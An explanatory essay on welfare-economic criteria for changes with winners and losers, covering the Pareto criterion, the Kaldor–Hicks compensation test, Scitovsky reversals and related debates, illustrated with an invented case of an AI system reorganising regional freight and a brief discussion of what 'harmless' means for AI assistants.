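# Judging actions that leave some people worse off: the Pareto criterion, the Kaldor–Hicks test and compensation

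## Winners, losers and the Pareto criterion

Most significant decisions help some people and hurt others. A new railway shortens journeys but cuts a farm in two, and a lower tariff on grain makes bread cheaper but farming less profitable. Welfare economists study whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people living in it, and have proposed several criteria for judging changes that have both winners and losers. Lawyers and philosophers also use and debate these criteria. Under the strictest, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), a change passes only if nobody loses. The looser Kaldor–Hicks test, which dates from 1939, requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Intermediate rules require someone to pay the losers, as when a state buys the land it needs for a road.

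Anyone who lets an AI system act for many people, or for one person in ways that affect many others, also has to choose among these criteria, knowingly or by default.

### Pareto improvement and Pareto optimality

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A state is Pareto optimal (many writers prefer "Pareto efficient") when no Pareto improvement on it is possible, so any gain to one person would make someone else worse off. "Better off" and "worse off" are relative to a baseline, usually the situation before the change.

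Let uᵢ(x) be a number that records how high person i ranks state x. A move from x to y is a Pareto improvement if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i, and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one person j. Each inequality compares a person's position in y with the same person's position in x, so the definition requires no comparisons between people. The numbers need to show only the order in which each person ranks the possible states.

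Suppose that Ada owns nine loaves of bread and one jug of wine, while Ben owns one loaf and nine jugs. Ada would give up as many as three loaves for a second jug, and Ben as many as three jugs for a second loaf. Swapping one loaf for one jug benefits both, so it is a Pareto improvement. They can keep making trades that benefit both until they would exchange bread for wine at the same rate. After that, any trade that helps one of them hurts the other. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) wrote that, at an optimum, the rate at which people would exchange one good for another must be the same for everyone who consumes both, and must equal the rate at which producers can make more of one by making less of the other.

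Now suppose that Ada owns all ten loaves and all ten jugs, and Ben has nothing. If Ada always prefers more to less and cares nothing for Ben's hunger, this state is Pareto optimal too, because anything Ben gained would have to come from her. *Welfare economics*, a post on the economics blog Interfluidity, illustrates this with a curve showing every way of dividing an economy's output between two people. At one end of the curve, one person owns everything and the other starves, and that end lies on the frontier just as the middle does. Hicks acknowledged that there is an indefinite number of optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth.

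Suppose Ada and Ben could have at most $100 between them, and the present arrangement gives Ada $40 and Ben $30 and wastes the other $30. Every split that uses the whole $100 is Pareto optimal, whether 50/50, 90/10 or 100/0, but only those that give Ada from $40 to $70 are Pareto improvements on the present arrangement. Hicks made the same distinction in a footnote, between the optima that a society can reach from its present position without harming anyone and the many others that it cannot.

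The criterion also leaves many pairs of states unranked. A 100/0 split of the $100 is optimal, while a 49/49 split is not, because $2 goes to waste. Yet moving from either split to the other is not a Pareto improvement. "Optimal" therefore implies much less here than it does in ordinary speech. The starting distribution also matters a great deal, because someone who begins with $95 can block, on Pareto grounds, every change that would leave them with $94.

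### Why economists gave up comparing people

Economists in the 1930s accepted such a weak criterion because of an argument about what anyone can know of another person's satisfaction. The older school, whose standard work was A. C. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), was willing to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Its case for taxing the rich to help the poor was roughly that the more people have of something, including income, the less they value one more unit of it. On this view, an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that the transfer does not much reduce production.

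Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted the law of diminishing returns to satisfaction as a claim about one person's choices but rejected its use to compare two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another at given prices, they can ask him or offer him the choice and watch what he does. But if they disagree about whether A, on £1,000 a year, gets more satisfaction at the margin than B, on £2,000, no observation can settle the question. A and B may each claim to get more, and a blood test would not measure their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. He argued that we could call the claim hateful and say that it leads to civil strife, but we could not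 refute it. He concluded that economic science alone does not show a graduated income tax to be less harmful than a poll tax that ignores income.

Robbins did not ban such comparisons or call them meaningless, though later writers often say he did. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length from a reply he published in 1938, in which he described his own politics as a "provisional utilitarianism", said that economists should go on assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and asked only that they admit where the assumption comes from. He thought its justification was "more ethical than scientific". The essay's publisher, the Mises Institute, promotes the Austrian School of economics, some of whose leading figures did want the ban. This reading is more credible because it goes against the Institute's interest in having Robbins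 as a famous ally.

Robbins could accept the obvious objection that a thousand dollars plainly does more for someone close to hunger than for a billionaire, because he disputed only whether an economist who makes that judgement is still speaking as a scientist. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay for students of economics and philosophy, develops a common-sense case of this kind, and reports that most economists nonetheless came to treat other people's minds as unknowable. Robbins won a narrow point about the scientific status of these comparisons, but much of the profession went further and stopped making them.

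Hicks compared the resulting problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers, all built on different principles. The economist can replace them with his own, which means deciding for himself what is good for society; Hicks left that to prophets and reformers. The economist can also add up the readings, but a sum needs weights, and the readings don't determine them. Counting everyone equally is only one possible set of weights. Or he can start with the changes that raise some readings and lower none, which are the Pareto improvements.

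Even the Pareto criterion rests on a value judgement, although Hicks thought that changes which meet it increase welfare from any point of view. Robbins also argued in the *Essay* that even if economists could measure total satisfaction, it would not follow that anybody ought to increase it. Similarly, showing that a change harms no one does not prove that anybody ought to make it. A person who objects to inequality in itself may oppose a reform that gives Ada another $1,000 and Ben nothing, and no economic theorem will prove that person wrong. But far fewer people would object to the Pareto criterion than to any particular set of weights.

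This near-consensus left economists able to recommend almost nothing. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the crisis to an example that the British economist Roy Harrod gave in 1938. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and let in cheaper foreign grain, landlords lost. Harrod argued that one can say the community gained more than the landlords lost only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and on Robbins's view science gives no warrant for doing so. So an economist speaking strictly as a scientist could not endorse free trade, the discipline's most famous recommendation.

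Interfluidity gives a numerical example. A closed country makes 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. When it opens its borders, it specialises in wine and ends up with 60 bottles and 50 bolts. But its skilled cloth-makers now pick grapes for a fraction of their old earnings and can afford less of both goods than before. Total output of both goods has risen, but the change fails the Pareto criterion because the cloth-makers are worse off. Hicks saw that under private enterprise any ordinary reform shifts prices, which helps the people on one side of a market at the expense of those on the other. He feared that economists would bring about the "euthanasia of our science" if they went no further than the Pareto criterion, and he and Nicholas Kaldor proposed their compensation test as a solution.

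### The freight example

An invented case shows how much the criteria can differ. An AI system reorganises a region's freight. Goods become cheaper to move, and 1,000,000 households, each with an income of $60,000 a year, gain $60 a year each. Demand for the work of 2,000 drivers falls, and each driver's income drops from $45,000 a year to $30,000. Nobody else gains or loses.

The households together gain 1,000,000 × $60, or $60m a year, and the drivers together lose 2,000 × $15,000, or $30m a year. The region has a net gain of $30m a year, and 500 households gain for every driver who loses. But each driver loses 250 times as much as each household gains. The gain is a tenth of one per cent of a household's income, which few families would notice, while the loss is a third of a driver's income.

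The reorganisation fails the Pareto criterion regardless of the size of the surplus. It would fail even if each household gained a billion dollars and a single driver lost one dollar.

The Kaldor–Hicks test gives the opposite result. The households could each give up $30, half of their gain, to replace the drivers' lost pay in full, and each would still be $30 better off. The change passes because they could do this, even if they pay nothing.

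Suppose the households do compensate the drivers. A levy of $30 a year on each household raises $30m, enough to return every driver to $45,000. The reorganisation and levy together then look like a Pareto improvement, provided that the levy costs nothing to collect and $15,000 a year makes up for what a driver has lost. The second condition is more doubtful. A driver may also value the work itself, or his standing among his colleagues, and need more than his lost wages to consider himself no worse off. The households' whole gain could cover at most $30,000 a year for each driver. If the drivers need more than that on average, no scheme of payment could leave everyone at least as well off as before.

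The last approach sets aside Robbins's objection and counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The reorganisation's gains are twice its losses in dollars, so without compensation it becomes a bad change once a dollar taken from a driver counts for more than two dollars given to a household.

Hicks did not believe that losers always have a claim to compensation. He considered this a question of distribution, on which interests conflict and no principle could win general agreement. But he thought economists should routinely consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, because most past reforms had gone through without any, and progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" large enough to discredit sound policy.

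### Harmless to whom?

AI developers have set themselves a version of the same problem. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned assistant as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". *Code Red!* (2025) glosses "harmless" as avoiding content that could cause physical, emotional or societal harm, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) still uses the three words to grade the goals that a model states, although developers have since written much fuller guidance on weighing harms against benefits. An action that helps someone and harms no one is a Pareto improvement, so "harmless", read literally, is the Pareto criterion. An AI system that obeyed it strictly would have to leave the region's freight alone. Askell and colleagues were mostly concerned with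 other things, such as offensive speech and requests for help with a bomb. They recognised that people's interests conflict, but left open how an assistant should combine the interests of more than one person. They also pointed out that if failing to act in someone's interest counts as harming them, helpfulness and harmlessness become a single requirement. They kept the two apart because active harm is, in practice, easier to distinguish from withholding a benefit. That choice matters a great deal in the freight example, since a system that declines to reorganise the freight spares 2,000 drivers but leaves a million households $60 a year poorer than they could have been.

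## Why almost no large action leaves everyone at least as well off

The 2,000 drivers lose because a machine does away with much of their work, but a change can fail the Pareto criterion even if nobody loses a job. As Hicks saw, a price change is enough. Suppose a town's only baker sells 100,000 loaves a year at $4 each. A second bakery opens across the road, and she cuts her price to $3 to keep her customers. If they all stay, they save $100,000 a year and she earns $100,000 less, though nobody has cheated her or taken anything she owned. Economists call such a loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. They usually leave it out of efficiency calculations because the buyers' gain cancels the seller's loss, but under the Pareto criterion one person's gain cannot offset another's loss. Price rises create losers too. When a large employer moves into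 a town and rents go up, landlords gain and tenants lose.

Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, calculated how well a government could compensate the people who lose from a policy that economists like, a tax on motor fuel to reduce carbon emissions. He modelled a tax of 10 cents a gallon using survey data on the spending of nearly 200,000 American households. On average the tax cost a household $91 a year, raised $90 and brought climate benefits worth $8.30, so the average household gains if the government hands the revenue back. But households burn very different amounts of fuel, and the government can't refund each household its own tax, because then fuel would in effect cost no more than before and nobody would burn less. It has to base the payments on things like income, family size and state of residence, which explain only about a third of the variation in fuel use. Sallee's preferred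 scheme paid households an average of $44 more or less than their actual burden and left 37% of them worse off.

These errors are too large for a Pareto improvement. Total payments roughly equal total burdens, so about half of the total error is underpayment, which comes to about $22 per household when averaged over everyone. The climate benefit is $8.30 per household, so even if all of it went to the underpaid households, it would cover little more than a third of what they are owed. In general, a Pareto improvement is impossible whenever E > 2g − d, where E is the average error, g is the average benefit, and d is the average amount by which burdens exceed revenue. Here E is $44, and 2g − d is 2 × $8.30 − $1, or $15.60.

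The 37% is probably not exact, because people recalled three months of spending for the survey and their mistakes make fuel use look harder to predict than it is. When Sallee raised the assumed harm from a gallon of fuel from 31 cents to $2, to include accidents and congestion, the share of losers fell to 15.5%. It fell to 3% when he also doubled drivers' response to the price and made the most extreme tenth of the data less extreme. He regarded these figures as limits on what is possible rather than realistic estimates, and even 3% of a large country is a lot of people.

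The more people an action affects, the more likely it is to leave someone worse off. Suppose that each person independently has a probability p of ending up worse off. The chance that none of n people does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is one in a million, the chance of no loser is 37% with a million people and about 2 in a billion with 20 million. For an even chance of harming nobody among 20 million, each person's risk would have to be about one in 29 million. Real risks are often correlated, however. If the only risk is a software fault that would hurt all 20 million people at once, and it has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the action will almost certainly harm nobody, even though the expected number of losers is still 20.

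### Minding other people's business

People also care how others live. If a resident's dislike of seeing driverless lorries, or disapproval of a book his neighbour reads, counts as a loss, then hardly any action is a Pareto improvement. One remedy is to give each person a private sphere in which only their own preferences count. The Indian economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small private sphere can conflict with the Pareto criterion.

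The best-known illustration of the theorem, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970, *Journal of Political Economy*), concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, since it might do the prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

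| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man has the final say over his own reading, the prude's choice ranks "nobody" above "prude", and the lewd man's ranks "lewd man" above "nobody". But both men prefer "prude" to "lewd man", so the Pareto criterion ranks "prude" above "lewd man". These three rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome a society picks, another ranks above it. Sen proved that no method of social choice can handle every possible set of preferences, respect every unanimous preference, and also give at least two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes.

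If each man decides for himself, the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not. The Pareto improvement is for the prude to read a book he hates to keep it from someone who would like it. Many people will conclude that some preferences shouldn't count. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, suggest instead that a person should have the final say only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. Each man's use of his right moves the other from his best outcome to his worst, so plausibly neither would have the final say. But a man's freedom to read a book would then depend on how much his neighbours mind. Ignoring preferences about other people's private lives avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which preferences those are, and the Pareto criterion appealed to economists partly because it seemed to spare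 them such decisions.

### The choice of baseline

So far "worse off" has meant worse off than today, but an action can also be compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a rival firm will automate the region's freight next year regardless, with the same effects. Compared with today, the AI's reorganisation costs a driver $15,000 a year, or $150,000 over ten years. Compared with what would have happened anyway, it costs him only the first year's $15,000, because he would have lost the same pay from the second year on. Each household's ten-year gain shrinks from $600 to $60 for the same reason. The reorganisation still fails the Pareto criterion, but only because of the driver's first-year loss.

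Now suppose that the rival's system would have cut the drivers' pay to $25,000 instead of $30,000. Each driver loses $15,000 in the first year and is $5,000 better off in every year after that, so he breaks even after four years and is $30,000 ahead after ten. Judged over ten years, the reorganisation is a Pareto improvement, although the drivers' pay falls by as much as before.

This baseline is easy to abuse. If two firms are both about to automate the freight, each can truthfully claim that the drivers would have lost the income anyway. By that measure, neither firm has harmed anyone, even though 2,000 people have lost a third of their income. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the estimate usually comes from whoever wants to act.

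A baseline can also be what people are entitled to. If the drivers have ten-year contracts at $45,000, the reorganisation leaves them with less than they have a right to. If they have only a right to sell their work for whatever it will fetch, they have lost nothing they were entitled to, and neither has the baker. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, their book on the economics of voting rules, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) discuss a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. They argue that everybody could agree to a scheme that taxes the affected householders and subsidises the factory's owners for the cost of cleaning up. The householders pay because the baseline is the situation in which the factory already smokes. If they have a right to clean air, the same scheme leaves them with less than they are entitled to. Deciding who is entitled to what requires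 a theory of rights, which the Pareto criterion doesn't include.

### Prospects and outcomes

An action passes the Pareto criterion ex ante if it improves somebody's prospects and worsens nobody's. It passes ex post if, once everyone knows how things turned out, at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose, leaving the drivers aside, that the reorganisation gives each household its $60 a year but also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that costs it $1m. The expected cost is $1 a year, so each household gains $59 a year on average. If every household would accept the risk on those terms, the change passes ex ante. But with a million households, there is a 63% chance in any year that at least one suffers the accident, in which case the change fails ex post.

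The ex post version is too strict for ordinary life. A household that buys fire insurance and has no fire is poorer by the premium, yet few people would say the insurance harmed it. The ex ante version also has problems. If Ada and Ben bet $100 against each other on an election, each sure of winning, the bet improves both their prospects as they see them, but it produces nothing and will leave one of them $100 poorer.

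The ex ante verdict also depends on how much people know when they judge, and more actions pass the earlier people judge them. The drivers know that they are drivers, so they can expect only a loss from the reorganisation. Suppose instead that the people who will fill the 1,000,000 household places and the 2,000 driving jobs judge it before they know which place they will get. Each has a 1 in 501 chance of losing $15,000 a year and will otherwise gain $60, for an expected gain of about $30. Anyone who cares only about averages would accept, though a cautious person might not.

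### People who would not otherwise exist

Large actions change who gets born. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, and reorganising a region's freight affects where people work, whom they meet and when they start families. After a few generations, hardly anyone living there would have existed without the reorganisation. The Pareto criterion compares a person's position with and without a change, but these people have no position without it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

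Suppose a region drains its groundwater. Everyone alive today gets richer, and the people who live there in 200 years are poor, though their lives are still worth living. If the region had conserved its water, different people would have lived there. If only those who exist either way count, draining the groundwater harms nobody and is a Pareto improvement, which is hard to believe. If never being born counts as a loss, each policy harms the people who would have been born only under the other, and no large action could ever pass. One could instead compare places in society, matching the poorest resident under one policy with the poorest resident under the other, whoever they are. This would count the later residents' poverty against draining the groundwater, but it requires judging that one person is better off than a different person, and Robbins thought that no observation could settle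 such a judgement.

### Unanimity and its price

The strict criterion gives every loser a veto. It also ignores what households miss out on if the freight stays as it is, because they lose nothing compared with today. It therefore favours whatever arrangement already exists. Suppose the region had reorganised its freight long ago and somebody now proposed going back. Each driver would gain $15,000 a year, but each household would lose $60, so the criterion would rule out the return too.

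Sallee acknowledged that someone who judges policies by total welfare has no reason to favour the status quo. His interest in Pareto improvements was practical, because even a small number of losers can organise and block a reform.

Knut Wicksell (1851–1926), a Swedish economist, thought that a veto could make taxation just. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) describes his 1896 proposal, in which the government presents each new item of spending together with the taxes that will pay for it, and parliament votes on the whole package, ideally by unanimity. Suppose a harbour costs $10m and is worth $15m to people on the coast and nothing to farmers inland. If everyone pays the same tax, the farmers' representatives will reject it. If only people on the coast pay, nobody has a reason to object. The rule protects a minority from paying for other people's benefits and pushes the project's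 supporters to find a division of the cost that everyone can accept. If they can't find one, the project may not be worth its cost.

Wicksell saw that under a unanimity rule a single member could block what nearly everyone wanted, or demand favours for giving up the veto, so he settled for large majorities such as three-quarters or seven-eighths. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, reports that Wicksell listed both the tyranny of accidental majorities and obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice.

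Wicksell also thought that consent meant little unless people started from a fair distribution, since one couldn't have "a just part of an unjust whole". Filoso points out that Wicksell wanted to make the starting point fair by taxing inheritance and wealth, but the rich would veto such taxes because they would lose on net. Wicksell's voting rule could therefore never have produced the distribution it needed in order to be just.

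Buchanan and Tullock gave the veto a different defence. They argued that, if bargaining were free, a person choosing a voting rule would always choose unanimity, because only under unanimity can nobody impose a cost on them without their agreement. Losers would not necessarily stop a project, since the winners could pay for their consent, as the households could pay the drivers for theirs. But bargaining is not free. Among 2,000 drivers with a veto each, any one could hold out for a share of the surplus. The two economists therefore had each person add up two costs: the harm they can expect from decisions that go against them, which falls as a rule requires more people to agree, and the cost of reaching agreement, which rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. With invented figures for a group of 100, the sum might look like this:

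| Members who must agree | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $400 | $50 | $450 |
| 75 | $150 | $100 | $250 |
| 88 | $60 | $250 | $310 |
| 100 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Here the best rule is a three-quarters majority. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, notes that if bargaining costs were all that mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship. A three-quarters majority will sometimes approve changes that fail the Pareto criterion, and people put up with these because the bargaining costs of full agreement are too high. The book does not claim that this rule makes better decisions than unanimity. Since everyone can do the same calculation, they might all agree on the rule, even though they will later disagree about what to do under it.

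This argument depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock assume that a citizen expects to take up positions more or less at random over a long series of decisions. That assumption is reasonable for someone whose interests vary from vote to vote, but much less so for a driver who expects the next ten decisions to be about automation. The driver may never recover what he loses, and would be wise to insist on a veto from the start.

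Rae (1975), a political scientist, rejected the ideal of government by consent and argued that it is logically unattainable. The freight example makes this plausible. Under a unanimity rule, one driver's veto can keep the old system in place, and a million households then have to live under an arrangement they would reject, without being asked for their consent.

### "Nearly everyone"

A compromise that approves any action leaving nearly everyone better off needs a threshold for "nearly everyone". The reorganisation in the example benefits 1,000,000 of 1,002,000 people, or 99.8%, so it would pass at Wicksell's seven-eighths but fail at 99.9%, and it is hard to see what could justify either figure over the other. The percentage also depends on who counts as affected. If nine million people in the next region each save a cent, including them cuts the share of losers from 0.2% to 0.02%, although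 the drivers are no better off.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much people gain and lose. Suppose a worse reorganisation gave each household one cent a year and still cost each driver $15,000. It too would benefit 99.8% of those affected, although the gains would total $10,000 and the losses $30m. If the region made 501 changes like this, each hurting a different 2,000 people until everyone had lost once, every change would benefit 99.8% of those affected, but by the end each person would have gained $5 and lost $15,000.

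One could instead limit how much any person may lose, say to $500 a year. That would block the reorganisation but allow Sallee's fuel tax, which costs even a household that burns five times the average amount of fuel about $455 a year before any refund. A limit on the number of losers would do the opposite, since 37% of households lose from the tax and only 0.2% of people lose from the reorganisation. The limit on individual losses seems closer to what most people care about, but it would also allow a change that took $499 from each of a million households and gave one person a dollar. Ruling that out requires comparing the gains with the losses in a common measure, and Kaldor and Hicks used money.

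## The Kaldor–Hicks test and its contradictions

In his 1939 *Economic Journal* reply to Harrod's puzzle about the Corn Laws, Kaldor conceded that an economist can never prove that a reform will hurt nobody, but argued that the economist doesn't need to. If free trade in grain raised the country's real income, the people who gained could have compensated the landlords in full and still been better off. For Kaldor that was enough to recommend free trade. Economists could judge production and leave distribution to politics. Lozada (2022), in *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of Potential Pareto*, quotes his view that whether anyone should actually pay the landlords is "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion".

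HET Website's *The Paretian System* finds hints of the idea in earlier work by Enrico Barone (1908) and Jacob Viner (1937). Hicks credited the American economist Harold Hotelling, whose 1938 paper on taxation and railway charges had treated the subject mathematically. Hicks's 1939 paper gave the idea a general form. A reorganisation was "permitted" if it would allow compensation and still show a net advantage, and an economy was not at an optimum while any such reorganisation remained possible.

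In one application, he asked whether a firm should be closed. The loss from closing it is the compensation its customers would need for doing without the product, plus what its owners and workers would need for earning less elsewhere. Closure passes the test only if the firm's workers and machines would create more value than this in their new uses, after subtracting what they are paid there.

### Two ways to measure a gain

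For this calculation, an economist has to express each person's gain or loss as a sum of money. Hicks worked out two ways to do this. The compensating variation (CV) is the sum that would return a person to their earlier level of wellbeing after a change. For a winner, it is the most they could give up without being worse off than before. For a loser, it is the least they would need to receive to be as well off as before, and it counts as negative. The equivalent variation (EV) is the sum that, if given or taken instead of the change, would have the same effect on the person's wellbeing.

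Let v(p, m) be the highest level of satisfaction a person can reach at prices p with income m. If prices and income go from p₀ and m₀ to p₁ and m₁, then:

v(p₁, m₁ − CV) = v(p₀, m₀)

v(p₀, m₀ + EV) = v(p₁, m₁)

Suppose a student has $100 a week and her satisfaction is the number of kilos of food she eats times the dollars she spends on everything else. She always spends half her money on food. At $4 a kilo, she buys 12.5 kilos and has $50 left. When the price falls to $1, she buys 50 kilos and has $50 left. After the price cut, she could give up $50 and be exactly as well off as before, since she would spend the remaining $50 on 25 kilos of food and $25 of other things, and 25 × 25 equals 12.5 × 50. So her CV is $50. If the price had stayed at $4, she would have needed an extra $100 a week to be as well off as the price cut makes her, so her EV is $100.

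If the price now goes back up to $4, she needs an extra $100 to make up for it, so her CV for the return is −$100. Measured by CV, she has gained $50 and lost $100, yet she is exactly where she started. Allan Feldman describes a round trip of this kind in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, and says it should "puzzle and disturb" readers. The sums differ because a dollar buys more when food is cheap. They would be equal if a richer student wanted no more food than a poorer one, but Lozada calls that a knife-edge case.

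### Compensating the losers or bribing the winners

A change passes Kaldor's test if, once it has been made, the winners could compensate the losers. Hicks's name is also attached to a second test, described on the HET Website, which a change passes if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up before it is made. In practice, economists usually check Kaldor's test by adding up everyone's compensating variation and Hicks's by adding up everyone's equivalent variation, and approve the change if the total is positive.

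In the freight example, the households' CVs add up to $60m a year and the drivers' to −$30m, so the reorganisation passes Kaldor's test. The households would want at least $60m a year to forgo the change, while the drivers would pay at most $15,000 each, or $30m in total, to keep their old incomes. The drivers' maximum offer falls $30m short, so the reorganisation also passes Hicks's test.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the drivers care about the work itself, so that each would need $35,000 a year to make up for losing it. Compensating them all would then cost $70m, more than the households gain, so the reorganisation fails Kaldor's test. But a driver on $45,000 a year can offer only part of that income to keep his job. If each would pay at most $20,000, the drivers can raise only $40m. The households would turn that down, so the reorganisation passes Hicks's test.

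In *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, Anthony de Jasay asks why such changes should need a test at all. If a dam is worth more to a region's towns than the farmland it floods, an entrepreneur could buy out the farmers, sell the power and leave no losers. He argues that anyone who says the cost of making deals prevents this should explain why the same cost would not hinder the state. This is a fair challenge for a dam, which has one builder and affects one valley. In the freight example, though, a million households each save $60 through lower prices, so nobody holds the $60m from which the drivers could be paid. A tax could collect the money more cheaply than a million separate agreements.

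### A change and its reversal can both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that each of two states can be better than the other by Kaldor's test. Suppose Ada and Ben both get satisfaction √x + √y from x loaves and y jugs of wine, so each prefers a mix of the two goods to the same total amount of just one. In state P, Ada has two loaves and Ben has one jug. In state Q, Ada has one loaf and Ben has two jugs.

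| | Ada has | Ben has | Ada's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 loaves | 1 jug | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Q | 1 loaf | 2 jugs | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Q, if Ben gives Ada 0.9 of a jug | 1 loaf, 0.9 jug | 1.1 jugs | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| P, if Ada gives Ben 0.9 of a loaf | 1.1 loaves | 0.9 loaf, 1 jug | 1.05 | 1.95 |

A move from P to Q helps Ben and hurts Ada. It passes the test because, once in Q, Ben could give Ada 0.9 of a jug, leaving both better off than they were in P. The move back to P helps Ada and hurts Ben, but it passes too, since Ada could then give Ben 0.9 of a loaf and both would be better off than they were in Q. As de Jasay describes the objection, the winners could bribe the losers to accept the change, and then the losers could bribe the winners to undo it.

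The contradiction arises partly because both states are wasteful. Ada has no wine and Ben has no bread, so they would gain by swapping even if nobody proposed a reform. Most of the gain that makes the imagined compensation possible comes from that swap. Lozada (2021) proves that if the total quantities of goods stay the same, any move from a wasteful starting point passes Kaldor's test, and a wasteful state even counts as an improvement on itself. The contradiction would disappear if Ada and Ben traded until no swap could help them both, because they have the same tastes, and two loaves and a jug can give them the same combinations of satisfaction as one loaf and two jugs.

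Scitovsky's own example of a reversal involved no waste. The simplest way to build a similar one is to give two people different tastes, though people with identical tastes can also produce a reversal if rich and poor spend their money in different proportions. Suppose Ada would always trade two jugs for a loaf, and Ben would always trade two loaves for a jug. We can then score Ada's position at two points a loaf and one point a jug, and Ben's at one point a loaf and two points a jug. The scores only record how each person ranks their own options, so comparing Ada's score with Ben's is meaningless. Their village can grow mostly wheat, which yields 20 loaves and 10 jugs, or mostly vines, which yields 10 loaves and 20 jugs.

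| | Ada has | Ben has | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5 loaves | 15 loaves, 10 jugs | 10 | 35 |
| Vines | 10 loaves, 15 jugs | 5 jugs | 35 | 10 |

There is no trade in either state that could help them both. Under wheat, Ben would like to swap loaves for jugs, but Ada has no jugs. Under vines, Ada would like to swap jugs for loaves, but Ben has no loaves.

Switching from wheat to vines passes Kaldor's test, because Ada could then give Ben her 15 jugs. She would score 20 instead of the 10 she had under wheat, and he would score 40 instead of 35. Switching back also passes, because Ben could then give Ada his 15 loaves. She would score 40 instead of the 35 she had under vines, and he would score 20 instead of 10.

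The contradiction arises because the distribution of wealth affects prices. Under wheat, Ben owns most of the harvest and likes wine, so a loaf trades for only half a jug. At that price the wheat harvest is worth 20 jugs and the vine harvest 25. Under vines, Ada owns most of the harvest and likes bread, so a loaf trades for two jugs. At that price the vine harvest is worth 40 jugs and the wheat harvest 50. Whichever crop the village grows, the other looks more valuable. Kaldor wanted to judge production apart from distribution, but here nobody can say which harvest is worth more without first knowing who will own it.

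Kaldor's test can also let the village change its crops again as part of the compensation. HET Website calls this the weak version of the test, and the version that only redistributes goods already produced the strong one. It shows that reversals can happen even under the weak version when a new technology changes what an economy can produce.

### Attempts at repair

Scitovsky proposed a double test, which counts a change as an improvement only if the change passes Kaldor's test and its reversal fails it. The reversal fails Kaldor's test exactly when the original change passes Hicks's, so a change must pass both tests. The double test gives no verdict between wheat and vines, which seems right.

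But the verdict can still depend on how people divide the goods. Suppose the village switches to vines and Ada gets the ten loaves while Ben gets all 20 jugs. Their scores are 20 and 40, both higher than under wheat. No division of the wheat harvest could match this, since giving Ada 20 points would leave Ben with at most 30. The switch now passes the double test, although the same harvest, divided differently, got no verdict before.

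W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test also fails to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the village could plant an older vine, which would yield 10 loaves for Ada and 18 jugs for Ben, giving them scores of 20 and 36. Switching from wheat to the old vine passes the test, because it makes both of them better off and no division of the wheat harvest could do as well. Next, the village could replace the old vine with the new one, which yields 20 jugs, and Ada could take 15 of them. Her score would rise to 35 and Ben's would fall to 10. This switch also passes. Ada could give Ben 14 jugs, leaving her with 21 points and him with 38, both more than under the old vine. No division of the old vine's harvest could match the new state, because giving Ada 35 points would leave Ben with only 6.

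So the new vine beats the old vine, and the old vine beats wheat, but the new vine does not beat wheat. A direct switch from wheat to the new vine would fail the double test, but if the village switched to the old vine first, both steps would pass, and Ben would go from 35 points to 10. Whoever decides which proposals come up, and in what order, can therefore determine where the village ends up. Lozada raises the same worry about the simpler tests, with an example in which two moves that each pass Kaldor's test leave one person with nothing. He also quotes Gorman's remark that Scitovsky does not seem to have imagined anyone using his criterion routinely.

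Paul Samuelson responded in 1950 by comparing every possible distribution. On his criterion, the vine harvest is better than the wheat harvest only if it could give Ben more points whatever Ada's score. If Ada gets 20 points, the vine harvest can give Ben 40 and the wheat harvest only 30. If she gets 35, the vine harvest can give him only 10 and the wheat harvest 22.5, so neither harvest is better. The new vine is better than the old one because it yields more wine and just as much bread.

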